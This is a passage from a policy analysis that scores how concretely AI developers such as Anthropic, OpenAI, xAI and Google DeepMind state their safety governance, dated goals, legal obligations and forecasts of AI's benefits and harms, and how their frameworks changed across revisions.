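| Assesses | In-house experts, who draft the risk report | Testing staff and the Safety Advisory Group |
| Advises | Staff who comment on the draft, and usually some outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
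| Can veto | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, for some risk reports only | The board, which can reverse a decision |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, runs the policy, approves decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts and receives reports of possible breaches. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell from the 2025 policy whether the officer was a decision-maker or an independent adviser. The current version points fairly clearly to a decision-maker, because the officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Anthropic doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, and so has a lot of power over rules that the officer must follow.

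The board and the Trust normally receive a risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. The board and the Trust can veto the decision to go ahead only when marginal risk plays a "major role" in it, and Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether it does. If the chief executive and the officer make that judgement, they control whether anyone can veto their decision.

Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to require an outside review of any risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Such a review could embarrass the company, particularly if it is public, but it can't stop a release.

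OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a strong adviser, but it cannot block anything or even "filibuster". Leadership can decide without the group. It also appoints members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who has the final say within the group. A member who objected too often might not be reappointed. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee but only 50% for independent challenge, which seems about right.

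In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its board's Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until the company had resolved safety concerns. The framework OpenAI published two months later describes powers to review and reverse decisions, but doesn't require leadership to wait for the committee before releasing a model. The power to delay is more useful than the power to reverse, since people may already have misused a model by the time a board withdraws it.

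The staff who run the tests have the least protection. OpenAI's appendix on decision-making gives duties to the advisory group, the leadership and the board committee, but not to these staff. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. Disbanding it would not have broken any rule in the appendix.

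OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document on its legal duties, assigns responsibility to companies, so a regulator knows which one to fine. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the European code. The Irish company's board oversees risk for European purposes. OpenAI refers readers to the appendix in its older framework to find out who approves a release.

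### Other companies, and the general pattern

G42, Microsoft and Google DeepMind differ in how they name roles, at least in the versions of their plans that Stelling and colleagues scored. G42's Frontier AI Governance Board has four named offices: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel. This makes the board's members easy to identify, but all four are managers, and the researchers called it only plausible that the board challenges anyone. Microsoft delegates authority over risk to designated senior executives, which earned it the top score for risk ownership (75%). It also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer but doesn't clearly define the officer's duties.

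Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework leaves decisions to an "appropriate governance function", whereas an earlier version named three councils. The phrase means that someone inside the company must approve a safety argument, but that could be a committee of independent-minded experts or the manager of the product awaiting release.

Across all twelve companies, the rules for deciding are much better than the arrangements for challenging a decision.

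| Governance practice | Scores across the twelve frameworks |
| --- | --- |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | Ten companies score 50% or more |
| Executive risk officer | Eight score 0%, so the median is 0% |
| Risk committee of managers | G42 scores 90%, nobody else more than 25% |
| Independent challenge to management | Seven score 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Seven score 0% |
| Oversight by a board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver score 90%, nine others 10% or less |

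A company can do well on the first row by writing that its chief executive approves every release after seeing the test results. It is useful for readers to know who is responsible, but the chief executive is also responsible for revenue. Other dangerous industries separate the people who assess risk from those who profit from taking it. Naver, a South Korean internet company, is unusual in giving the final decision to its board or the board's risk committee.

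Some of the zeros look worse than they are. Amazon and Meta score zero for internal audit because their safety frameworks give internal auditors no role, but both are large listed companies that almost certainly have them. A company can also score zero for an executive risk officer and still have someone in charge. OpenAI, for example, scores zero there despite its detailed decision procedure.

Audits also vary in what they cover. G42 promises a yearly external audit of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that the Responsible Scaling Officer had approved a risk report on time, but would not judge whether the officer should have approved it.

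### Recurring duties

Some deadlines recur, such as a duty to test models every six months, while others are dates by which a company hopes to finish something. It is usually easier to hold a company to a recurring duty, because the duty never expires and a missed deadline is easy to notice.

| Developer | Interval | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naver | Three months, or when performance rises sixfold | Test its models |
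| Microsoft | Six months at most | Test its models again, to catch improvements made after training |
| G42 | Six months at most | Report test results to its governance board and executives |
| OpenAI | Six months | Decide whether to update its report on its most capable models |
| Anthropic | Three to six months | Publish a risk report |

The details for Naver, Microsoft and G42 come from Stelling and colleagues, who found that seven of the twelve companies had little or no commitment to regular testing.

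The intervals are similar, but the duties are very different. Microsoft has to run tests, whereas OpenAI only has to decide whether to update its report. It can leave the report unchanged if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the European code. Of the five duties, only Anthropic's requires the company to publish something each time.

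Naver's rule combines a calendar with a measure of progress. If progress multiplies by *g* each year, the time it takes to multiply by *k* is:

time in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

If Naver measured performance by computing power and algorithmic efficiency combined, which rise ninefold in a year in Anthropic's example, a sixfold rise would take about ten months at that rate (ln 6 ÷ ln 9 = 0.82 years) and about five months at double speed. The three-month deadline would come first in both cases. The sixfold clause would matter only if performance rose more than 1,296-fold (6⁴) a year. The clause is also hard to interpret, because a model that scores 20% on a test can't improve its score sixfold.

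Anthropic's earlier rule was better balanced. It required a full assessment every six months or after a fourfold gain in that same combined measure. A fourfold gain takes nearly eight months at the normal rate, so the six-month deadline would have come first. At double speed it takes less than four months, so testing would have sped up along with the research. Stelling and colleagues gave the rule 100%, their highest score for testing frequency. Anthropic's current policy omits the rule and instead ties assessments to risk reports and to significantly more capable models.

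When a company commits to testing at precise intervals, even small delays are visible. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline that then applied. It said the extra time had produced better tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months. The delay probably put nobody in danger, but a company that had promised only to test "regularly" would not have had to disclose it or explain why it wanted more time.

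Even when a developer publishes its reports on schedule, the public can be left with old information. An Anthropic risk report covers the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose one report covers the models as of 30 January and appears on 1 March, and the next appears on 1 September. By the end of August, the latest full report is seven months out of date. According to METR's recent figures, the length of task that models can manage doubles about every 3.6 months.

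Anthropic partly fills this gap with extra reports. It must publish a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but it has no deadline for making that determination.

### Anthropic's dated goals

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap has contained twelve main goals since February 2026. The dates in the table come from the roadmap's October version (Anthropic, 2026) and from *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026), an archive of goals Anthropic has finished or changed. The scores use the five-part scheme, and Anthropic reported the results itself.

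| Goal | Target date | Score | Result by 5 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | 6 | Finished on 29 March |
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | 6 | Recorded as done on 2 April |
| Share policy proposals for managing AI risks | 1 July 2026 | 7 | Recorded as done on 8 July |
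| List and cost what extreme security would need | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | 6 | "Broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that checks which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | 6 | Done |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | 5 | Partly done, then retired |
| Publish a policy proposal on outside evaluators working within AI companies | 15 December 2026 | 7 | Not yet due |
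| Outdo outside testers at finding flaws in filters | 1 January 2027 | 5 | Done on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | 5 | Not yet due |
| Record and analyse all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | 5 | Not yet due |
| Publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | 7 | Not yet due |
| Make a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | 5 | Not yet due |

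None of the goals has a trigger, so none could score above 8. They all lose a further point because Anthropic writes "we" instead of naming an officer. Their scores differ on the action and the evidence. For instance, a system for "effective" investigations gets 1 for the action because people could disagree about whether it was effective.

The three goals that score 7 are all promises to publish policy documents. They are the only goals that pass the falsifiability test, because anyone can see whether a document has been published. The public has to take Anthropic's word for whether it has built or improved something inside the company. So the easiest goals to check are among the least closely connected to the safety of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic can meet the goal on the pace of development by explaining why it has no proposal.

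Six goals were due by 5 December. The data report was clearly on time, and Anthropic says it completed the prototype on the day of its deadline. The company recorded the security projects a day after their target date and the policy proposals a week after theirs. Its entries don't show whether it finished them on time, but delays that short hardly matter.

The study of extreme security went less clearly to plan. Anthropic made the inventory and built prototypes to find out how much such security would slow its staff down, but it "did not focus on" the matching physical security because it preferred to do other work. It had also promised to decide on next steps within two weeks of finishing the first phase. It announced them on 19 October, nineteen days after the date it gives for finishing that phase, so the public can't tell whether it decided in time.

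The goal on Claude's constitution had the most mixed outcome. Anthropic kept the public text up to date and tested its models' behaviour against it. It also ran a new check on a sample of its training data, but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That is a reasonable explanation, and a later run also found nothing. Anthropic had also promised to "thoroughly red-team" (search for weaknesses in) its arguments that its models were safe. It conceded that it had done this less extensively than it intended, and gave no reason.

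Anthropic then retired the whole goal while it considers what would work better. It still promises to update the public constitution within ninety days, but it has no other dated goal for alignment, the work of making sure that models don't cause harm of their own accord. It has at least one dated goal each for security, safeguards and policy.

### How much the dates bind

The roadmap's goals are "not hard commitments", so Anthropic can miss or move a date without breaking its policy. It promises only to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal when the reason is that it can't achieve it. It could still weaken a goal for other reasons, and a company can nearly always say that its priorities have changed.

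But some of the duties around the goals are firm. Anthropic must maintain a roadmap, keep the old versions available, and discuss changes and missed goals in its risk reports. Quietly deleting a target would break the policy, but missing one and reporting it would not. Anthropic has been fairly candid so far. In July, for example, it logged a correction after finding that it had published the wrong date for the security study.

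GovAI pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and suggested that the company could commit to minimum staffing or spending for its goals. That would help most with goals like the security study, which Anthropic delayed to free up staff. GovAI still thought the roadmap was valuable, because Anthropic's previous policy had set high standards for future models without explaining how the company would meet them. That seems right on balance, since outsiders can check more about a soft goal with a date than about a firm promise to meet an undefined standard.

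### A deadline from outside

An outside authority can set a deadline that a company can't change alone. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation while keeping it under the control of its nonprofit. A public benefit corporation has to consider a public mission as well as profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed that October, records the conditions under which the state would not object to the change.

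One condition gave OpenAI a year to add a director who would sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the corporation's. This affects the veto described above, because the Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the nonprofit's board. A director who sits on both boards may have to review decisions they helped make.

The condition scores 8. It has no trigger, but it requires a particular body to take a definite action before a fixed date, and outsiders can check who the directors are. It therefore passes the falsifiability test, unlike most of Anthropic's roadmap goals. It isn't very strict, since the other directors can outvote a single newcomer. The one-year deadline passed in late October 2026, and it is unclear whether OpenAI met it.

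OpenAI made a similar agreement with Delaware. Under the two agreements, the attorneys general can meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year. OpenAI must also give them 21 days' notice of changes that might undermine their monitoring. No developer's own framework has a close equivalent to these recurring duties, which OpenAI owes to officials who will notice if it neglects them.

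Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, counts 20 concessions in the two agreements. It considers the most important one to be that the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions about safety and security. That duty is much stricter than the duty to appoint a director, but much harder to check, because it concerns the directors' reasons. If they delayed a safety measure to protect revenue and said they did it for the mission, the attorneys general would need evidence from the board's private discussions to prove otherwise.

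## Are benefits described more concretely than plans for harms?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks powerful AI might cut cancer deaths by 95%. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of its models helping with a biological attack. This contrast could easily make AI developers seem more specific about benefits than about harms.

That comparison is unfair because it mixes a forecast with a commitment. The cancer figure is a forecast from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A developer risks little by making a forecast precise but can risk a lot by making a commitment precise, so a fair test has to compare forecasts with forecasts and commitments with commitments. The factory above the trout stream could make both forecasts and commitments about its benefits and its harms.

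| | About benefits | About harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | "Our new line could double the town's income by 2035." | "A leak could kill half the trout by 2035." |
| Commitment | "We will pay the town 5% of our profits every March." | "We will shut the line within thirty minutes of a leak." |

Suppose the owner gives an exact figure for the town's future income but says nothing definite about leaks. The owner may be playing down the risk. But if the promised payment to the town is just as vague, the owner more likely avoids firm promises of every kind.

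SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute don't rate what developers say about benefits, and no published study appears to have scored benefits and harms with the same instrument. One rater assigned the scores below, and a second rater could easily differ by a point on any of them. For both benefits and harms, the scores cover the most concrete important passage in each text, because quoting only a company's worst sentences would make any company look vague. Under one new rule, a forecast gets 1 for evidence if official statistics would settle it but the forecaster doesn't name them.

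### Forecasts

The passages come from Amodei's 2024 essay, its sequel *The Adolescence of Technology*, and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in January 2026 that Amodei wrote the sequel to jar people and provoke public debate about the risks. The points are for outcome, size, date, probability and evidence, in that order.

| Forecast | Passage | Total | Points | Main weakness |
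| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei, benefit | For cancer, "reductions of 95% or more in both mortality and incidence seem possible" | 6 | 2, 2, 1, 0, 1 | No probability |
| Amodei, harm | AI "could displace half of all entry-level white collar jobs" in 1 to 5 years | 5 | 1, 2, 2, 0, 0 | No probability, and no agreed way to count |
| OpenAI, benefit | "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries" | 5 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 0 | A very low bar |
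| OpenAI, harm | The risks of superintelligent systems are "potentially catastrophic" | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | No date or probability |

Amodei's two forecasts are about equally concrete. The cancer forecast has a clear outcome and size, and most of it could be checked against national death statistics. It gets no credit for probability because "seem possible" is as vague as "could".

Its date isn't fixed, because Amodei is predicting what will happen in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means, among other things, a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, in which case the period would end between 2031 and 2036. But if cancer deaths had hardly fallen by 2036, he could reply that powerful AI had arrived late, and his critics would have to dispute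 that before they could show he was wrong.

Even so, readers can do something with a figure like 95%. Amodei notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate, the time needed for a 95% reduction is:

years = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 ≈ 148

For the forecast to come true in ten years, death rates would have to fall by an average of about 26% a year. A steady decline of that size would be obvious in the statistics within two or three years, but the forecast could also come true through a late breakthrough.

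Amodei also explains his reasoning. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Very few researchers make these discoveries, often later than they could have. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that biology is short of talent and that AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. He doubts that a hundredfold increase is possible, because experiments on cells, animals and people take time however clever the scientist is. He bases his main forecast, 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, on the tenfold rate.

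The forecast about jobs has a firmer date. Amodei first made it in 2025, so the period ends in 2030 whether or not powerful AI has arrived by then. The outcome is less clear, because he writes in one place that AI could "displace" the jobs and in another that it will "disrupt" them. If software does half of an accountant's work, the job is disrupted, but the accountant still has it. There is also no standard count of entry-level white-collar jobs to check the forecast against, and Amodei complains that government data on how firms use AI are not detailed enough.

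By his account, many chief executives, technologists and economists agreed with the forecast. Others accused him of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that there is a fixed amount of work. In a long reply in January, he argued that AI differs from earlier machines because it is advancing faster, covers most of what people can do with their minds, and improves quickly wherever users find a weakness. Some critics had missed the dates and thought he was describing job losses that had already happened. The number probably helped start this argument, since economists would have found little to dispute in a warning that AI "may affect employment".

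Amodei's other forecasts of harm are less precise. He thinks there is "a serious risk of a major attack" with biological weapons over a few years, with casualties potentially in the millions. This forecast also scores 5, because the outcome is clear and everyone would know about such an attack, but "serious risk" isn't a probability. Anthropic's tests in mid-2025 suggested that AI models might be doubling or tripling an attacker's likelihood of success in some areas. Readers can't turn this into a forecast without a starting figure, since tripling a 1 in 1,000 chance is very different from tripling a 1 in 10 chance. Amodei also writes that the risk of AI systems turning against people has "a measurable probability of happening", but he doesn't give a figure.

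He has a reasonable excuse for being less concrete about biological weapons. The objection he takes most seriously is that few of the people AI could help would want to carry out such an attack or have the patience for months of work. He calls this "very flimsy protection", but nobody knows how many people would do it, so any exact probability would be little more than a guess. His figures for progress in biology are guesses too, as he admits, but biologists can at least compare them with the past century of progress.

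OpenAI's pair of forecasts fits the suspicion better, since its forecast of a benefit scores 5 and its forecast of a harm scores 2. The company says in which years it expects AI to make discoveries but gives no date for a catastrophe. But the forecast about discoveries describes what AI will be able to do, which could help or harm people. On benefits that people would feel, OpenAI writes that AI systems will "help people understand their health" and speed up progress in fields such as materials science. That scores 1 because the outcome is loosely described. OpenAI is fairly exact about its technology but vague about how it will affect people's lives, for good or bad.

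Its dated forecasts are also hard to prove wrong. Almost any new result would count as a "very small" discovery, and the forecast for larger discoveries covers "2028 and beyond", which has no end date.

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, is vague about benefits as well. According to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026), he wrote in July that AI could bring "a new age for humanity" greater than the Industrial Revolution. That claim scores 2. On the dangers, he wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that "nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen", which is candid but isn't a forecast.

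Comparing the best passage from each side doesn't show how typical those passages are. Amodei's 2024 essay contains many more figures for benefits, including a human lifespan of 150 years, than its sequel contains for harms. Some of the benefit figures are less useful than they look. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people might not know within the essay's timeframe of 5 to 10 years whether the lifespan had doubled. Somebody who was 50 when the treatment arrived wouldn't turn 150 for another century.

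### Commitments

The points here are for a trigger, an action, a responsible party, a deadline and evidence. The last two rows repeat the scores for the companies' safeguards against biological weapons.

| Commitment | Passage | Total | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's co-founders, to share benefits | They have "pledged to donate 80% of our wealth" | 4 | 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| OpenAI, to share benefits | Research grants of "up to $100,000" | 3 | 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 |
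| Anthropic, to limit harms, in an essay | A "feasible goal for 2026" is that Claude almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution | 5 | 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 |
| OpenAI, to limit harms, in an essay | "No one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to control them | 4 | 1, 1, 0, 2, 0 |
| Anthropic, to limit harms, in its framework | Filters at least as robust as its first ones, with other safeguards | 8 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
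| OpenAI, to limit harms, in its framework | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | 8 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 |

Both companies are more concrete about limiting harms than about making sure that people receive the benefits. The gap is small in their essays and posts alone, but large when their safety frameworks are included.

The co-founders' pledge is the most concrete of the benefit promises. It specifies an exact share and covers a small group of identifiable people, but it has no deadline, no named recipients and no public record. Amodei mentions it among his remedies for job losses, so another rater might count it as a commitment to limit harm, but it would score 4 in either category.

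In 2024 Amodei wrote that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI made rich countries richer and did little for poor ones. He guessed that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He also suggested aiming, over the same period, to make people in developing countries substantially healthier than people in rich countries are today. He said this would take a huge effort and that "both AI developers and policymakers should help", but he didn't say what Anthropic would do.

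Amodei also described a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, which he thought would raise sub-Saharan Africa to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person, such growth would give about $5,000 after five years and about $12,400 after ten, slightly below China's figure of around $13,000. Population growth would delay it further. The scenario is precise enough for readers to check, but no person or company is responsible for achieving it.

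OpenAI announced its grants in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page for a paper of policy ideas that it released in April. To support work that builds on the ideas, the company offered grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. "Up to" is discretionary language, because a grant of $500 would fulfil the offer. By 9 June the company had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing possible recipients. OpenAI also promised to open a workshop in Washington in May to discuss the ideas. That promise scores 7 and is falsifiable, since anyone could check in June whether the workshop had opened, but opening a workshop does very little to share the wealth from AI.

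Anthropic's goal for Claude on preventing harm has a date but is otherwise vague. The phrases "almost never" and "the spirit of" are open to interpretation, and Anthropic runs and publishes the tests itself. The essay is more exact about Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, which it says cost close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Amodei points out that nothing requires companies to keep such filters and that they could save money by dropping them. At 5%, a developer that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would save $50 million. The essay doesn't promise that Anthropic will keep its filters, but Anthropic's framework does.

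OpenAI's sentence about superintelligent systems gets 2 for deadline because it applies before release. But "no one should" is a rule for everybody, and OpenAI doesn't promise in the post to follow it. Most of the post's other recommendations take the same form. For example, frontier developers "should agree on shared safety principles", and society should support making AI tools widely available. OpenAI describes itself as "deeply committed to safety" without naming anything it will do.

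A wider search of the companies' charitable work might find better promises about benefits. But nobody seems to have written the equivalent of a safety framework for benefits, with a threshold at which a company must start sharing its gains and an officer responsible for making sure it does.

### One list for both sides

The April paper allows a cleaner comparison because OpenAI wrote about benefits and harms in the same document, for the same readers. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises each proposal in a line or two. Eleven proposals are about an "open economy" and nine are about a "resilient society". They include a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, a "right to AI", audits of the most capable models and a system for reporting incidents.

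The difference in concreteness between benefits and plans for harms disappears when OpenAI uses the same kind of document for both. None of the twenty summaries contains a date or an amount. The most concrete proposal on benefits would automatically expand support such as cash, training and wage insurance when disruption from AI "exceeds defined thresholds", which the list doesn't define. The most concrete proposal on harms would require audits before and after release for a "narrow set of highly capable models" that threaten national security. Both proposals score 3, with one point each for the trigger, the action and the timing, and none for the responsible party or the evidence.

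Readers quoted in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) disagreed about whether this vagueness mattered. Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser on AI, gave OpenAI credit for putting the ideas on paper but had heard all of them in Senate meetings in 2023 and 2024. Feliz said the problem was "the gap between naming the solutions and building real mechanisms to achieve them". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has clashed with OpenAI, called the paper "a real improvement" on earlier ones that were "even more floaty and high-level", and liked the proposals on audits and incident reports. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought the paper was worth taking seriously as a way to set the agenda, but warned that OpenAI had more at stake than anyone else in how the discussion turned out.

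Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* was more favorable, calling the paper more visionary and comprehensive than anything governments had produced. That may be true, but a visionary proposal may still not specify who would pay for it.

*OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) gives the harshest reading, describing OpenAI's paper as marketing copy in the form of policy. Salvaggio compares the paper's ideas with Senate Bill 1047, a California bill that called for outside audits, incident reports and a public computing cluster. OpenAI opposed the bill and lobbied the governor to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have objected only to the details, or to a single state making the rules. Still, the company opposed a drafted bill, which is about as concrete as a policy proposal can be,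 and now recommends similar ideas in general terms.

### Why developers write this way

Salvaggio attributes this to promotion. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had an interest in making the future sound both wonderful and manageable. Amodei has raised a similar concern, explaining in 2024 that Anthropic rarely discussed AI's benefits partly because companies that do "can come off like propagandists".

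If promotion were the main cause, developers would be specific about benefits, vague about harms and reluctant to promise anything expensive. OpenAI's November 2025 post fits this pattern quite well. Amodei's jobs forecast fits it badly, because few companies advertise by warning that their product could displace half of the country's junior office workers, though the warning might appeal to employers. Promotion also doesn't explain why both companies make firmer promises about harms than about benefits, since generous promises about benefits would presumably be better publicity.

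The kind of document matters at least as much. Amodei wrote the 2024 essay about a world in which "everything goes right" with AI, and he included many details because he thought "a concrete vision does more to advance discussion" than an abstract one. Safety frameworks are procedures for staff to follow. Much of the contrast between "95%" and "sufficiently minimize" therefore comes from comparing an essay with a procedure. The list of twenty ideas supports this, although it is only one document.

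Legal risk only partly explains why companies write vaguely about preventing harm. California can fine a company for breaking its own safety framework, while a wrong forecast about cancer carries little legal risk. Company lawyers therefore have a good reason to add "may" and "as appropriate" to a framework. But if legal risk explained most of the vagueness, the frameworks would be the vaguest of these documents, and they actually contain the most concrete commitments.

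Amodei's other reason is that nobody yet knows which rules will work. He learned from Anthropic's experience with its own safety framework that "it's very easy to end up being too rigid", with lines that seem important in advance but look silly later. He wants laws to begin with transparency and become stricter as evidence of particular dangers builds up. He thinks there is "a decent chance" that much more significant action will eventually be justified, if there is stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". This trigger scores 1 because he doesn't say what that evidence would be.

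His own plans soon changed. In January he described stopping or even substantially slowing the technology as "fundamentally untenable", and in November he announced the delay in training Anthropic's next model. A rigid plan made in January might well have been wrong by November, but readers could not have predicted the delay from the January essay.

Amodei is therefore more willing to risk getting details wrong when he describes benefits than when he proposes rules. This is defensible because a bad rule can do much more damage than a bad forecast. But that difference doesn't explain why he is less exact about whether the dangers can be overcome, which is also a forecast. He believes they can if people act decisively and carefully, and adds, "I would even say our odds are good." That forecast scores 2, with one point for the outcome and one for "good". He could have given a percentage without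 committing Anthropic to anything, and readers could have compared it with other people's estimates.

The last explanation is that developers can't do everything themselves. Amodei writes that "the only solution is legislation" for companies that neglect the risk of losing control of AI systems, and that a problem as large as mass unemployment will ultimately need government intervention. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). A company can't set a deadline for Congress, so these proposals include no responsible party or date.

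By July, the three companies' chief executives broadly agreed on what they wanted from the US government. That month, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all favoured outside testing of the most capable models before release, and a body that could limit access to those "deemed too dangerous". The phrase does not specify who would judge a model too dangerous, or by what test.

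Hassabis's version has the most detail. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes a standards body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share their models with it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and Hassabis hoped it would be running "before year-end". The proposal to share models scores 5, with one point for each part. It would score higher if sharing were compulsory and developers couldn't wait until the day before release, which "up to 30 days" allows. Hassabis, at least, was more specific about a safeguard than about the new age that AI might bring.

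Companies can already do some of these things alone, so needing a government's help is only a partial excuse. OpenAI proposes giving the public structured ways to influence how developers design and align AI systems, and Salvaggio points out that the company "could implement this tomorrow". Amodei suggests there may be value in companies publicly promising not to stockpile military hardware or use their products for propaganda. Anthropic could make both promises without a new law or a scientific breakthrough, but Amodei makes neither in the essay.

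Companies also influence what governments do. Calvin told Goldman that he hoped OpenAI's paper meant an end to attacks on politicians who support the policies in it. He was referring to Leading the Future, a political fund whose biggest donor is OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, who described the paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", thought the industry should put its money and lobbying skills behind ideas like those in the paper.

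A developer could also make a promise that takes effect once a government acts. OpenAI could write, "If Congress creates a public wealth fund, we will transfer 1% of our shares to it within 90 days." Google DeepMind could write, "Once the United States has a standards body for AI, we will give it every new Gemini model 30 days before release." Both of these invented promises would be falsifiable and would score 9, losing a point only for "we".

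## Have revisions and new laws made the plans more or less concrete?

Companies revise their safety frameworks often, so a rating can be out of date within months. Comparing versions shows which commitments a company made more specific and which it loosened after trying to follow its plan. Since early 2025, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have mostly added dates, reports and topics while removing numbers and firm consequences. New laws have added more dates and topics but have done little to restore the numbers.

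The scores below use the same five-part scheme.

### xAI's four editions

In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm, it "would immediately notify and cooperate with" law enforcement agencies. In August, xAI (2025) changed this to "If we determine it is warranted, we may notify". It also replaced "would" with "may" in the other steps it listed, which were to cut off the accounts involved, shut down the system and review the event.

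The February wording was a little weaker than it looks, because xAI introduced the list as steps it would "potentially" take. A strict rater could therefore give the February shutdown promise 1 for action instead of 2, in which case its total would not have fallen. The promise to notify the police would still have become vaguer, because xAI removed the word "immediately".

A less noticeable edit may have mattered more. In the February version, safeguards were "adequate only if" Grok's test results fell within the stated thresholds. In the August version, the need for some safeguards "may depend on" the results. xAI also stopped listing the areas that would each have their own risk owner (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control).

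xAI's thresholds became more exact, but its description of what it would do in an emergency became less so. Its February table had placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)", and the company put off choosing the real figures. In August it set two limits for release, 1 in 20 for restricted questions and one half for lying on the MASK test.

xAI (2025) rewrote the framework again on 30 December, two days before California's new AI law took effect. It replaced its own threshold of 100 deaths with the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. It added reviews before release and before extensive internal use, and made risk owners responsible for periodic audits. Both numerical limits survived, and so did every "may" in the emergency list.

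In June 2026, xAI (2026) removed both limits and the names of the tests. It now "may utilize" benchmarks to measure whether its models could help with weapons. The shutdown clause also became vaguer, and now refers to the increased likelihood of "a risk" instead of "a catastrophic event". But xAI also made some firmer promises. It "will only proceed" with a model if it determines that the risks are acceptable, it will carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year, and it will send incident reports to the authorities by the legal deadlines.

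| xAI's promise | Feb 2025 | Aug 2025 | Dec 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the authorities | 5 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Shut down a dangerous system | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Withhold a model that fails its tests | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The bottom row stays at 7, although xAI's plan changed in June. It used to have a precise trigger with no definite consequence, and now it has a definite consequence, but the trigger is whatever xAI considers unacceptable. The jump in the top row comes from the law, which sets deadlines for incident reports. Those reports cover only what has already happened, and xAI has dropped its statement about warning the police of an imminent threat.

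### Google DeepMind's small words

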